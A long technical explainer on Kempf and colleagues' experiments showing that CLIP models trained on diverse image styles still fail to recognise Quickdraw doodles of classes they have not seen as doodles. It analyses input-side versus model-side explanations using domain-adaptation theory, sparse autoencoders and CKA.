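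Kempf and colleagues found the same overall pattern with two other measures. One counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's top five. The other, the F1 score, penalises a class both for images the model misses and for images it wrongly assigns to that class. They also plotted effective robustness during training, and the mixtures with many domains again scored higher, except on Quickdraw.

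No mixture gave good results on doodles. The highest accuracy, 4.8%, came from the mixture without doodles. That is well above chance, so something the model learned from the other styles applied to doodles. But when Kempf and colleagues added doodles of the 330 other classes, accuracy fell to 1.7%. They kept the total size fixed, so these doodles also replaced some images in other styles, which may explain part of the drop.

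### How close the models come to an upper bound

The accuracies in the table are hard to compare across domains because some domains are harder to classify than others. An infograph, for example, may contain text, charts and several objects besides the labeled one. Low accuracy on infographs could simply mean that they are difficult for any model of this size.

Kempf and colleagues therefore trained upper-bound models, whose training sets also include test-domain images of the 15 otherwise unseen classes. When the test domain is doodles, the model is trained on doodles of lions, saxophones and so on before it classifies new ones.

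The next table compares the mixture of all domains with its upper-bound model. The last two columns are not in the paper, but follow from its accuracies. The first of them is the mixture's accuracy divided by the upper bound. The second starts from the accuracy of the photographs-only model and gives the fraction of the remaining gap that the mixture closes:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{mixture}} - \text{acc}_{\text{photographs}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{upper}} - \text{acc}_{\text{photographs}}}$$

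| Domain | All domains, but only part of the test domain | Upper bound | Share of the upper bound | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 27.6 | 36.6 | 75% | 45% |
| Infograph | 12.7 | 18.8 | 68% | 13% |
| Painting | 34.6 | 41.8 | 83% | 6% |
| Quickdraw | 1.7 | 51.5 | 3% | 2% |
| Sketch | 28.1 | 44.3 | 63% | 35% |

Infographs are hard even for the upper-bound model, which gets only 18.8% of them right. The model that never saw infographs of the 15 classes reaches about two thirds of that accuracy. Doodles have the highest upper bound of the five domains, but the model trained without doodles of the 15 classes reaches only 3% of that bound.

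Part of this contrast arises because DomainNet has far more doodles per class than clipart images or infographs, so the upper-bound model for doodles has more examples to learn from. But this can't explain the failure, because even if the upper bound for doodles were as low as the one for infographs, 1.7% would be only 9% of it.

The last column shows that a high share of the upper bound can have different causes. Paintings have the highest share, but the photographs-only model already reaches 82% of the upper bound, and the other styles add almost nothing, since the 6% in the table is well within the variation between runs. For clipart and sketches, photographs provide part of the performance and the other styles add a good deal more. Neither helps much with doodles. For example, training on photographs of lions barely helps the model recognise a doodled lion, and neither does adding paintings,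 sketches and clipart of lions along with doodles of other things.

The term "upper bound" is also a little too strong. The upper-bound models for the mixture of photographs and the test domain were more accurate in every domain, reaching 56.0% on doodles and 50.3% on sketches, probably because that mixture includes more test-domain images. So 51.5% is this kind of model's accuracy when trained on a particular number of doodles, and training on more might raise it.

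### Seen and unseen doodle classes

Kempf and colleagues checked whether low accuracy on doodles meant that the model had learned nothing useful about them. They took the model trained on all domains, including doodles of 330 classes, and measured its accuracy on seen and unseen classes separately. It correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from the 330 seen classes and 1.7% of those from the 15 unseen classes.

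This is the experiment's central result because it rules out most of the simple explanations. The image encoder can evidently distinguish hundreds of classes of doodles, so the style alone doesn't explain the failure. The 15 classes aren't new to the model either. Its training data included lions, for example, in photographs, paintings, sketches, clipart and infographs, with captions that named them.

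Players are also unlikely to have drawn these 15 things especially badly. The upper-bound model got 51.5% on the same test set, almost exactly what the first model got on the classes it had seen. These classes therefore seem about as easy as the rest once a model has seen doodles of them.

The model can recognise doodles of other subjects, and it can recognise lions in five other styles, but it can't combine these abilities to recognise a doodled lion. The same kind of model does this moderately well with sketches, where it reaches 28.1%.

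A model could reach 50.7% on doodles by learning to detect lines, corners, wheels and ears, which it could then use for any class. It could also reach the same accuracy by learning what a typical doodle of each class looks like, but that wouldn't help it with a class it hadn't seen. We can't tell from the accuracies alone which of these the model learned, so Kempf and colleagues examined its internal features and circuits.

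The bias towards seen classes must also play some part. If a doodled lion is a circle with a jagged ring around it, and the model has seen many doodles of the sun but none of lions, "sun" is a reasonable answer. But this bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model trained without any doodles could not have learned which classes appear as doodles, and its accuracy was still only 4.8%.

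The wording of the captions doesn't explain the failure either. When Kempf and colleagues removed all mentions of style from the DomainNet captions, accuracy was 46.2% on seen doodle classes and 0.7% on unseen ones.

### What the upper bound leaves open

Many Quick, Draw! drawings are unfinished or poor, so the 12% accuracy of an ordinary CLIP model didn't show whether the problem was the model or the drawings. The upper-bound model is fairly small, yet it picks the right class out of 345 for about half of the doodles in this test, so at least that many contain enough information to be classified. Bad drawing may explain why accuracy stops near 50%, but it can't explain an accuracy of 1.7%.

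The other domains may not contain the same information, though. Suppose that most players draw a television, one of the 15 classes, as a box with two antennas on top, while the televisions in the photographs, paintings and clipart are mostly flat screens. An upper-bound model could learn from other doodles that a box with antennas is a television. A model that had only seen televisions in other styles couldn't learn this, however well it used its training data, because the feature that identifies the doodle isn't in that data. The input-side explanation, which attributes the failure to what the images do or don't have in common, would apply in this case.

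Suppose that players draw a traffic light as a tall rectangle with three circles in it. That shape also appears in photographs and clipart of traffic lights, but a model trained on those images might mostly rely on the red, yellow and green, which work well everywhere except in doodles. It would then fail on doodled traffic lights even though the shape was in its training images. This would fit the model-side explanation.

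In both examples, the upper-bound model does well and the model trained without doodles of that class fails. The upper-bound result shows that doodles contain information about the class, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. To do that, we need to know whether the other domains also contain this information, which the accuracies reported so far don't measure.

### Adding the missing images gradually

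Kempf and colleagues also tested what happens between the two extremes of no images and all available images of the 15 classes in the test domain. They added increasing numbers of these images to the training set and fitted two curves to the resulting accuracies:

$$\text{linear: } \text{acc}(n) = a + b\,n \qquad\qquad \text{log-linear: } \text{acc}(n) = a + b\log n$$

Here $n$ is the number of added images, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each curve. On a linear curve, each additional image raises accuracy by about the same amount. On a log-linear curve, each doubling of $n$ raises accuracy by about the same amount, so going from 50 to 100 images helps as much as going from 200 to 400.

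The relationship was roughly linear for clipart, infographs, paintings and sketches, but strongly log-linear for Quickdraw. The first doodles of a class therefore improved accuracy much more than later ones.

The steep start has at least two possible explanations. The model may already have most of what it needs to recognise doodles and lack only the connection between a class and its doodles, which a few examples can supply. Alternatively, doodles of one class may be so similar that a few of them represent the rest. This is quite plausible, because doodles have no background, colour or shading. In that case, the steep start mostly reflects the dataset rather than the model.

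In every domain, accuracy was still rising when the training set included all the available images, which is another reason not to treat the upper bound as a ceiling. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao et al., 2024) predicts that zero-shot accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of training examples. Kempf and colleagues compare their results with this prediction, and only the doodles clearly follow it.

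If the curve shows a large improvement from a few doodles per class, then a small number of doodles in web training data could greatly improve a CLIP model's accuracy on Quickdraw. A model that does well on doodles may have seen only a few of them, which would be hard to find among hundreds of millions of images.

### Replications

Kempf and colleagues repeated the comparison of the four mixtures with two other image encoders, the Transformers ViT-S-32 and Swin-T. They also replaced ImageNet-Captions with two larger collections of captioned web images, CC3M and CC12M, which originally contained about 3 million and 12 million pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent, with clipart first and sketches second.

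| What changed | Photographs only | Test domain left out | Photographs plus part of the test domain | All domains, but only part of the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S-32 encoder | 12.0 / 5.9 | 15.1 / 8.2 | 12.7 / 5.8 | 13.8 / 8.3 |
| Swin-T encoder | 17.1 / 11.3 | 20.3 / 15.2 | 17.4 / 10.4 | 22.3 / 14.0 |
| CC3M as the base | 32.2 / 31.5 | 31.6 / 35.1 | 28.4 / 30.5 | 35.5 / 33.6 |
| CC12M as the base | 39.6 / 48.3 | 46.1 / 51.2 | 38.5 / 41.7 | 48.7 / 51.7 |

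Training on the mixture of all domains worked better than training on photographs alone in all eight comparisons, although the gains were small for ViT-S-32, whose accuracy was low throughout. Adding the other styles but not the test domain also helped in every case except clipart with CC3M. Kempf and colleagues report the same trends after replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's.

With CC12M, the mixture that included part of the test domain did slightly better than the one that left it out, which is the opposite of the result for sketches in the main experiment. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to domain contamination. They found many sketches and clipart images in CC12M, so leaving out the DomainNet sketches doesn't remove all sketches from the training data. The "photographs only" label therefore doesn't really apply to the CC12M row.

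These replications cover only clipart and sketches. Kempf and colleagues didn't have the computing resources to repeat everything, so they chose the two domains where diversity had helped most. This is a sensible way to check that the benefit of diversity is real, but it doesn't test the failure on doodles. For CLIP, the evidence for that failure comes from one image encoder, one base dataset and one loss, although an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier trained on class labels failed in much the same way.

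The choice of base dataset could matter a lot. With CC12M, the model trained without any DomainNet sketches reached 48.3% on sketches, more than the upper-bound model in the main table, which was trained on ImageNet-Captions and sketches of the test classes. A larger and more varied base might help with doodles too, so it would be useful to test the four mixtures on Quickdraw with CC12M. The 12.1% that Son and colleagues measured for a CLIP model trained on web data is some reason to expect a limited improvement.

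## The two-part explanation and its first part, shared input features

The accuracies don't show whether doodles lack features that the other images have or whether the model fails to use those features. In their two-part explanation, Kempf and colleagues make a claim about each possibility and connect the two claims with "as a result".

### The argument as premises

Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

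1. Images of the failing domain share few input features with images of the other domains.
2. Therefore, the model forms few intermediate features and circuits that work for both.
3. If the model never saw a class in some domain, what it learned about that class elsewhere can help there only through features and circuits that work for both.
4. So the model fails to recognise the class in that domain.

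Premise 1 is an empirical claim about images, which we could in principle check without training a model. Premise 2 contains an empirical claim about the trained model, which researchers can check by looking inside it, but its "therefore" adds a causal claim. Doodles could share few input features with photographs, and the model could use few common circuits for the two, without the first causing the second. Kempf and colleagues, for example, first suspected that the wording of the captions kept doodles apart from the other domains. To support the causal claim, we would have to change how many features the images share, keep everything else the same, and see whether the circuits change too.

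Premise 3 is closer to a principle than to an observation. If the training data contain no doodled lions, the model has to learn about lions from other domains. There are small exceptions, since a model could identify a doodled lion by elimination or learn from text, such as a caption explaining that people doodle a lion as a circle with a jagged ring. The template captions for DomainNet contain no such explanations, so learning from text hardly matters in these experiments.

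The conclusion follows only if "few" means "too few". Kempf and colleagues write that generalisation needs "sufficient" sharing, but they don't give a threshold. If "sufficient" just means "enough for the model to succeed", the argument is true by definition and explains nothing. To explain the model's accuracy, the argument needs a measure of sharing that doesn't depend on that accuracy.

### Four constructed cases

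"Sharing few features" can describe quite different situations. Four invented cases help to tell them apart.

Suppose we assign a made-up symbol to every class, such as a triangle with a dot for "lion" and two crossed lines for "saxophone". We then train a model on photographs of all 345 classes and on the symbols for 330 of them. Nothing in a photograph of a lion indicates which symbol stands for it, so no model could learn the other 15 symbols. At best, it could detect that a symbol is new and guess among the 15 remaining classes, for an accuracy of 1/15, or 6.7%. An upper-bound model would still get nearly all of them right.

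If you trace the outline of every object in a set of photographs and erase the rest, every outline in the resulting drawings is also in the photographs. A model that learned to recognise lions by their fur will still fail on the drawings, because they contain no fur. *The representation of object drawings and sketches in deep convolutional neural networks* reports a similar problem in real networks, where a bias towards texture contributes to poor performance on drawings, specifically in the later layers. After fine-tuning only those layers on drawings, the network could recognise drawings using the features its earlier layers had learned from photographs. Because the fine-tuning used drawings, the result doesn't show that a network could recognise drawings without training on any.

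A colour negative replaces each colour value $v$, on a scale from 0 to 1, with $1 - v$. Whether a photograph shares features with its negative depends on what we compare.

| What we compare | Photograph and its negative |
|---|---|
| Colour values, pixel by pixel | correlation of exactly −1 |
| Positions of the edges | identical |
| Orientation of the edges, ignoring which side is darker | identical |
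| Orientation of the edges, counting which side is darker | reversed everywhere |
| Colour of a yellow banana | blue |

All five rows are correct. Until someone names the measurement, "these domains share few input features" is neither true nor false.

The last model is trained on colour photographs of all classes and grey sketches of 330 classes, and the outlines in the two domains match closely. Early on, the network splits images by whether they have colour, and each branch has its own outline detectors. The model recognises sketches of the 330 classes but fails on sketches of the other 15, such as lions, because only the colour branch learned their outlines and sketches never activate it. Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP may have a separate circuit of this kind for doodles. The circuits in this example are separate even though the outlines match, so finding separate circuits in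 a model is not evidence that its training images had little in common.

### Input-side and model-side explanations

The two kinds of explanation are defined by whether the training data contain the information the model needs. The data lack it in the glyph example, so changing the architecture or the loss would not help. Because the information is present in the examples of the line drawings and the separate circuits, a different model trained on the same images could succeed there.

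- An **input-side explanation** traces the failure to the images. The features that identify the class in the test domain don't identify it in any domain where training showed that class, so every model that learns only from those images will fail.
- A **model-side explanation** traces the failure to the trained model. The images share features that would be enough to recognise the class, but the model ignores them or uses them in only some of the domains.

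As the negatives show, both explanations depend on which features are meant. Both can also be partly right. For example, a doodled lion may share little more than a round outline with photographs of lions, and the model may use even that outline poorly.

Kempf and colleagues attribute the failure to images that had too little in common, with the model's circuits as the link between the images and the failure. Someone who thinks the cause lies in the model could accept all their findings about circuits and reject only their claim about the images.

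*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes a similar distinction among adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Some alterations add or remove features that are useful in the data. Others, which the paper calls "adversarial bugs", exploit a weakness specific to one set of model weights.

### Defining an input feature

Research on adversarial examples also offers an exact definition to start from. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For a yes-or-no question such as "is this a lion?", let $y$ be 1 for lions and −1 for everything else. The feature is $\rho$-useful in a domain $D$, for some $\rho > 0$, if

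$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho$$

The left-hand side is the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ over the images $x$ in the domain and their labels. Suppose $f$ measures how furry an image looks, and half the photographs show lions. If $f$ averages 0.8 on the lions and −0.8 on the rest, the left-hand side is 0.8. In doodles, which have no fur, it would be around 0. A feature's usefulness therefore depends on the domain, and a natural first definition of a shared feature is one that is $\rho$-useful in both domains, on the same scale and in the same direction.

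This definition is too broad for comparing domains. "Any function" includes the function that returns 1 for every lion in any style and −1 for everything else. That feature is perfectly useful in every domain, so even the arbitrary glyphs would share it with photographs. The claim that two domains share few input features makes sense only for a limited family of functions, chosen before anyone looks at the labels in the test domain. This family might contain measurements of edges, texture and colour.

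A feature can also be useful in both domains but at different thresholds. Suppose lions have more than 100 edges in photographs and more than 10 in doodles, while other objects have fewer. The number of edges identifies lions in both domains, but a classifier that learned the threshold of 100 from photographs would reject a doodled lion with 20 edges.

For this argument, an input feature must be a function of the pixels that we can compute without the model under test. It must come from a family of functions fixed in advance, and it must be useful for predicting the class in at least one domain.

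Such features need not be visible to people. Ilyas and colleagues took images from a standard dataset, altered each one imperceptibly until a classifier assigned it to a different class, then labelled it as that class. To a human, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, yet new models trained on it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that really do predict the classes. They remark that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

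### Why CLIP can't measure its own inputs

The obvious way to compare doodles with photographs is to run both through CLIP and take the cosine between their embeddings. For a model with image encoder $\phi$, that gives

$$s(x, x') = \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big)$$

But $\phi$ is the model whose failure we want to explain, so a low similarity may mean that the images have little in common, or that CLIP doesn't represent what they have in common. The texture-reliant model from the second case would give a photograph and its traced outline a low similarity, although every line in the drawing comes from the photograph. Citing that low similarity as the reason for the failure would be circular, because the similarity is computed from the model's own representations.

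The two meanings of "feature" are easy to confuse. Ilyas and colleagues define features as functions of the image, but when they need the features of a particular network, they use the activations in its second-to-last layer. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) goes further and defines features as the outputs of neurons, while still describing them as attributes of an image, such as the number of wings. Mixing the two meanings does no harm when studying which patterns a classifier uses, but a list of the classifier's neurons can't show whether a pattern exists that it doesn't use, which is the question here.

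Using another copy of CLIP would not solve the problem either, because two models with the same architecture, loss and training images tend to miss the same things.

### Measures that avoid the circularity

**Hand-made descriptors** are formulas written by a person rather than learned by a network. For edges, we can divide an image into cells and count how many edges in each cell run in each direction. For texture, we can compare every pixel with its neighbours and count the resulting patterns, and for colour we can use a histogram. These descriptors don't involve CLIP, but they can only find what their designer thought of, and small choices can change the result. With the negatives, for example, the result depended entirely on whether we counted which side of an edge is darker. Line drawings are another example, because a pencil line has an edge on both sides, while the border of an object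 in a photograph usually has only one, so the same outline can produce different counts in a drawing and a photograph.

Images from two domains can also look similar without sharing the features that identify a class. A colour histogram would rate doodles as closer to sketches than to paintings, but greyness doesn't help distinguish a lion from a saxophone. Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted LAION using texture-based labels, which have the same limitation because they separate styles without comparing outlines. A better use of descriptors is to train a simple classifier on the descriptors of photographs and test it on those of doodles.

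**Independent encoders** are networks trained separately from the model under test. They can pick up patterns that nobody would think to write down, but their results depend heavily on their own training data. An encoder trained on labelled doodles may place doodled and photographed televisions close together only because of those labels, while one trained only on photographs may rely on texture as much as CLIP does.

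Ilyas and colleagues built modified datasets using one network and got the same results when they trained other architectures on them, which is some reason to attribute the features to the data. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, varied the training method and found that such features were much less useful under contrastive training. They treated a feature as a filter that turns one image into another, for example by keeping only the edges. To measure a feature's usefulness, they trained an encoder on the filtered images and tested how well a linear classifier could predict the classes from the encoder's output. They used a small version of ImageNet to prepare images containing only the features that tiny alterations can flip. These images gave 64.5% of the accuracy that the original images gave with ordinary supervised training, but only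 7.4% with SimCLR's contrastive training.

CLIP's training is also contrastive, though it matches images with captions. CLIP might therefore barely learn a feature that a supervised classifier finds in both doodles and photographs. We should treat agreement between encoders as a fact about the images only if the encoders differ in training method as well as architecture.

**Human judgement** is the easiest measure to interpret. If people can match doodled tractors with photographs of tractors, the two seem to have something in common. But adults know the conventions of drawing. Someone may recognise a box with two antennas as a television because they have seen other drawings of televisions, and the model lacks that knowledge. We could ask people which outlines match without asking what the doodle shows, but this would only reduce the influence of that knowledge, not remove it. People also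 can't see the imperceptible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, so they can underestimate what two domains share as well as overestimate it.

For all three measures, a positive result is more informative than a negative one. If a simple classifier learns to recognise tractors from edges in photographs and can then recognise doodled ones, the two domains share features for that class. If it fails, they may still share features that the descriptor didn't capture. A good case for the premise that doodles share few input features would therefore need failures on several quite different measures.

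### Distance between domains and the best common classifier

In *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) gave a bound on how badly a classifier can do when it moves from one domain to another. It applies to yes-or-no questions. Let $S$ be the source domain, $T$ the target domain, and $\mathcal{H}$ the family of classifiers that the learner can choose from, such as all possible weights for a given network. For every classifier $h$ in the family,

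$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the fractions of source and target images that $h$ gets wrong. The other two terms are

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim S}[h(x)\ne h'(x)] - \Pr_{x\sim T}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\Big|$$

$$\lambda = \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big(\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\big)$$

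The term $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is the distance between the domains. It is based on how often two classifiers from the family disagree on source images compared with how often they disagree on target images. The distance is twice the largest difference that any pair can produce, so it lies between 0 and 2, and it doesn't depend on the true labels. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error, measured against the true labels, that any single classifier in the family has on the two domains.

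The proof compares $h$ with that best classifier, $h^*$. On target images, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on target images is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ higher than on source images. On source images, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

$\lambda$ can be large even when the distance is 0. For example, two offices might stamp their files with the same two symbols but give them opposite meanings. The images are identical, so the distance is 0. But any rule that is right about a stamp in one office is wrong about it in the other, so $\lambda$ is 1.

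Photographs and glyphs are the reverse case. A large network could detect whether an image is a glyph, look it up in a memorised table if so, and otherwise use an ordinary photograph classifier. That network would make few errors in either domain, so $\lambda$ is close to 0. But the distance is at its maximum of 2, because two such networks can agree on every photograph and disagree on every glyph. The bound includes half the distance, which is 1, so it allows an error of 100%.

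Loosely applied to 345 classes, this bound helps interpret the doodle result. The upper-bound model is a candidate for the classifier that $\lambda$ refers to, since it handles doodles along with the other domains and gets about half of the doodles right. So a network that works reasonably well for both exists, but the learner doesn't find it without doodles of the missing classes. For a large network, the distance term is probably near its maximum for doodles. It is probably near its maximum for sketches too, because a large network can easily tell either of them from photographs. The bound therefore permits failure in both domains and doesn't explain why the model does so much better on sketches.

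The bound is more informative for a small family, such as weighted sums of edge measurements. A low $\lambda$ then means that a single rule about edges works for both photographs and doodles, which is close to what "shared input features" should mean. To check that the family isn't too flexible, one can swap the doodles' class names, so that all doodled lions are labelled saxophones and so on, and recalculate $\lambda$. If it is still low, the family can memorise each domain separately, so a low $\lambda$ with the true names wouldn't show that the domains share anything.

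### Adding one domain at a time

The most direct evidence about which domains share useful features comes from Kempf and colleagues, who added styles to the training mixture one at a time. They ran the experiment with sketches and with clipart as the test domain, starting from photographs plus 330 classes of the test domain and ending with all domains. Accuracy on the 15 unseen classes rose by about nine points for sketches and ten for clipart, and the domains contributed very unequally to these gains.

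| Test domain | Additions that helped most | Additions that did little or slightly hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch | clipart, paintings | infographs, doodles |
| Clipart | sketches, or doodles if added first | infographs and doodles, once sketches and paintings were in |

Sketches and clipart help each other, and Kempf and colleagues suggest that the two may draw on similar visual features. This is a reasonable reading, because the number of styles alone can't explain the gains. If it could, infographs should have helped as much as clipart did.

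Doodles were among the best first additions when the test domain was clipart, but paintings and infographs were better additions once the training set contained sketches. Kempf and colleagues suggest that a model may learn similar features from sketches and doodles, since both are mostly grey images of contours, so whichever is added second would contribute little. They leave testing this explanation to future work.

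That would also explain why doodles helped so little with sketches. In that test, the training set already included sketches of 330 classes, so the model could have learned about contours from those. The number of doodles may also matter, because when the total number of images is fixed, adding so many doodles replaces more of the other images.

If this explanation is right, it is hard to reconcile with the premise that doodles share few input features with the other domains. Doodles can stand in for sketches and improve accuracy on clipart only if they have something useful in common with both. By the definition above, sharing is also symmetrical, because a feature shared by doodles and clipart is useful in both, whichever one the model trains on. But the benefit doesn't look symmetrical, since adding doodles helps with clipart, while training on clipart and all the other styles leaves CLIP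 at under 5% accuracy on doodles.

The asymmetry could come from the features the model learns. A model trained on clipart bananas can rely on yellow, but doodles have no colour, so a model trained on doodled bananas has to learn the curve, which is useful in both domains. A more mundane possibility is that training on any drawn images of the 15 classes makes the model less likely to assign clipart to the 330 classes it has seen in that style, whatever features the drawings and clipart share.

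The experiment measures accuracy after training, so it can't separate the effect of input features from the effect of what the model does with them. Kempf and colleagues also didn't run it with doodles as the test domain, where the premise matters most.

### The evidence on doodles themselves

The final version of the paper, which Kempf and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, illustrates the doodles' lack of shared features but doesn't measure it. An appendix shows four random examples from each of the six domains and notes that some domains look more alike than others, but its only comment on doodles is that they are typically grey, like sketches. In the main text, Kempf and colleagues refer to "stark visual differences" between doodles and other images as part of a conjecture about the captions. The similarity measurements all concern the trained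 model. The abstract, the numbered finding on this question and the slides from their talk mention only sharing inside the model.

The premise is still plausible, because doodles keep little more than the outline and arrangement of parts, and hurried players distort both. But this shows only that doodles share fewer features with photographs than paintings do, not that they share too few.

Ordinary classifiers, which learned from class labels instead of captions, give a rough minimum for how much doodles share with the other domains. The classifier trained on photographs got 0.7% of the test doodles right. Adding paintings, sketches, clipart and infographs, but no doodles, raised this to 10.1%, about twice CLIP's accuracy on the same mixture. So the other domains contain features that identify some doodles, and the images allow higher accuracy than CLIP reached. But the 10.1% could come mostly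 from one or two classes. Doodled bananas may have much in common with other bananas while doodled barns have almost nothing in common with other barns, so the premise of shared features may hold for only some classes.

When the training data also included doodles of the other 330 classes, the classifier's accuracy fell from 10.1% to 0.7%. The test doodles were the same, and they had just as much in common with the photographs, paintings and sketches of their classes. The added doodles displaced some of those images, but many were left, and it's hard to see how that alone could cause so large a drop. Most of it must come from what the classifier learned to do with the features, which makes it a model-side failure.

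## Shared features inside the model

CLIP may also fail on doodles because it represents them with different features from other images. If so, models that generalise better should use more of the same features across domains, and doodles should have the least in common with other domains. To look for both patterns, Kempf and colleagues counted shared features in the final embeddings of clipart and sketches, where generalisation works fairly well, and compared activations in the middle layers of a model that fails on doodles.

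### Counting features in the embedding

The 1,024 numbers in one of these embeddings are hard to interpret individually because each can depend on several properties of the image. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few directions from a much longer list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable property, so that a sketch of a dog might be written as 0.8 times "dog" plus 0.3 times "pencil lines".

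The autoencoder has an encoder $f$, which turns the embedding $\mathbf{a}$ into 4,096 numbers, and a decoder $g$, which tries to rebuild $\mathbf{a}$ from them. In between, the ReLU function $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{a}) = \lVert \mathbf{a} - g(\mathbf{s}) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{s} \rVert_1, \qquad \mathbf{s} = \phi(f(\mathbf{a}))$$

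The first term measures the decoder's error in rebuilding the embedding. The second adds up the activations in $\mathbf{s}$, so using many of them raises the loss. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild every embedding perfectly and still spread each property over thousands of activations. $\lambda$, here 0.0001, sets the balance between the two terms.

Kempf and colleagues trained their autoencoders on embeddings of CC12M and DomainNet images. For each class in each domain, they found the $k$ most important features, then calculated the percentage shared between pairs of domains. For example, if two of the top five features for photographed penguins are also in the top five for clipart penguins, the overlap is 40%. They averaged the overlap over the 15 test classes and over $k$ = 5, 10, 15 and 20.

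The table shows how many percentage points the overlap rose by when the training mixture became more diverse. The accuracy columns show the corresponding gains for the same kind of model, calculated from the CC12M results.

| Change from photographs only to | Clipart, overlap | Clipart, accuracy | Sketch, overlap | Sketch, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test domain left out | +7.1 | +6.5 | +4.1 | +2.9 |
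| All domains, but only part of the test domain | +6.9 | +9.1 | +3.4 | +3.4 |

Overlap and accuracy rose together, and both rose more for clipart than for sketches. But in both domains, of the two diverse mixtures, the one with the larger gain in overlap had the smaller gain in accuracy. The changes in overlap are also modest. If the increase were the same at every $k$, 7.1 points would mean about 1.4 more shared features among the top 20.

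The count used the CC12M models because the autoencoders extracted poor features from the ImageNet-Captions models used in the main experiments. CC12M contains drawings, so even the "photographs only" model had seen both styles. The count also doesn't cover doodles. It supports a link between feature sharing and success in two domains where CLIP does well, but the failure occurred in a different domain and in different models.

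The autoencoder might use one feature for all lions or separate features for photographed and drawn ones, depending partly on the length of the list and on $\lambda$. Each CLIP model has its own embedding space and needs its own autoencoder, so some of the difference in overlap could come from the autoencoders.

### Comparing how a model arranges classes

For the middle layers, Kempf and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of representational similarity. CKA compares the similarities between pairs of inputs, not the individual numbers in the activations (*MIPIC*, 2026). For example, if a model's activations for photographed lions are close to those for photographed tigers and far from those for photographed saxophones, CKA measures whether its activations for doodles of these classes have the same arrangement.

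CKA usually compares two networks on the same images, so that each row of both tables belongs to one image. No doodle corresponds to a particular photograph, so Kempf and colleagues matched classes instead. Let $\mathbf{X}$ have one row per class with the average activations for its photographs, and let $\mathbf{Y}$ have the same for its doodles. Then $\mathbf{K} = \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}^\top$ and $\mathbf{L} = \mathbf{Y}\mathbf{Y}^\top$ contain the similarity of every pair of classes within each domain, and

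$$\text{CKA}(\mathbf{K}, \mathbf{L}) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(\mathbf{K}, \mathbf{L})}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(\mathbf{K}, \mathbf{K})\,\text{HSIC}(\mathbf{L}, \mathbf{L})}}, \qquad \text{HSIC}(\mathbf{K}, \mathbf{L}) = \frac{\text{tr}(\mathbf{K}\mathbf{H}\mathbf{L}\mathbf{H})}{(m-1)^2}$$

Here $m$ is the number of classes, $\text{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $\mathbf{H}$ subtracts the average over classes. The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) is large when the same pairs of classes are similar in both domains. Dividing by the square root puts the result between 0, for unrelated arrangements, and 1, for identical ones.

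This example, with invented numbers, has four classes and activations of two numbers each.

| Class | Photographs | Sketches | Doodles |
|---|---|---|---|
| lion | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| penguin | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| tractor | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | (−1, 2) |
| aircraft carrier | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) |

In the photographs, the first number separates animals from vehicles, and the second separates things on land from things at sea. Every column already averages to zero, so CKA simplifies to

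$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{Y}^\top \mathbf{X} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \mathbf{X}^\top \mathbf{X} \rVert_F \, \lVert \mathbf{Y}^\top \mathbf{Y} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For photographs and doodles this gives 128 / 272 = 0.47. For photographs and sketches it gives exactly 1, because the sketches are the photographs rotated by a quarter turn. CKA ignores rotation and uniform scaling, as *POUR* (2025) proves.

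A readout fitted to the photographs would still get all four sketches wrong. The sketched lion, at (−1, 2), is closest in direction to the photographed tractor. The same readout would get all four doodles right, because each doodle's two numbers have the same signs as those of the matching photograph. So a readout can fail on another domain when CKA is 1 and work when CKA is much lower.

### The result for doodles, and how reliable it is

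Kempf and colleagues calculated CKA for the model trained with style-neutral captions, whose final embeddings of doodles lie closer to those of other images. In its intermediate representations, doodles were still the domain least similar to the others, and the gap was wider for the 15 unseen classes. They found the same pattern with a kernel that gives more weight to close neighbours.

The result for the seen classes is more informative. This model recognised nearly half of the doodles from these classes, so it had learned to classify doodles without arranging them the way it arranges other images. We would expect this if it relied partly on features that only doodles activate.

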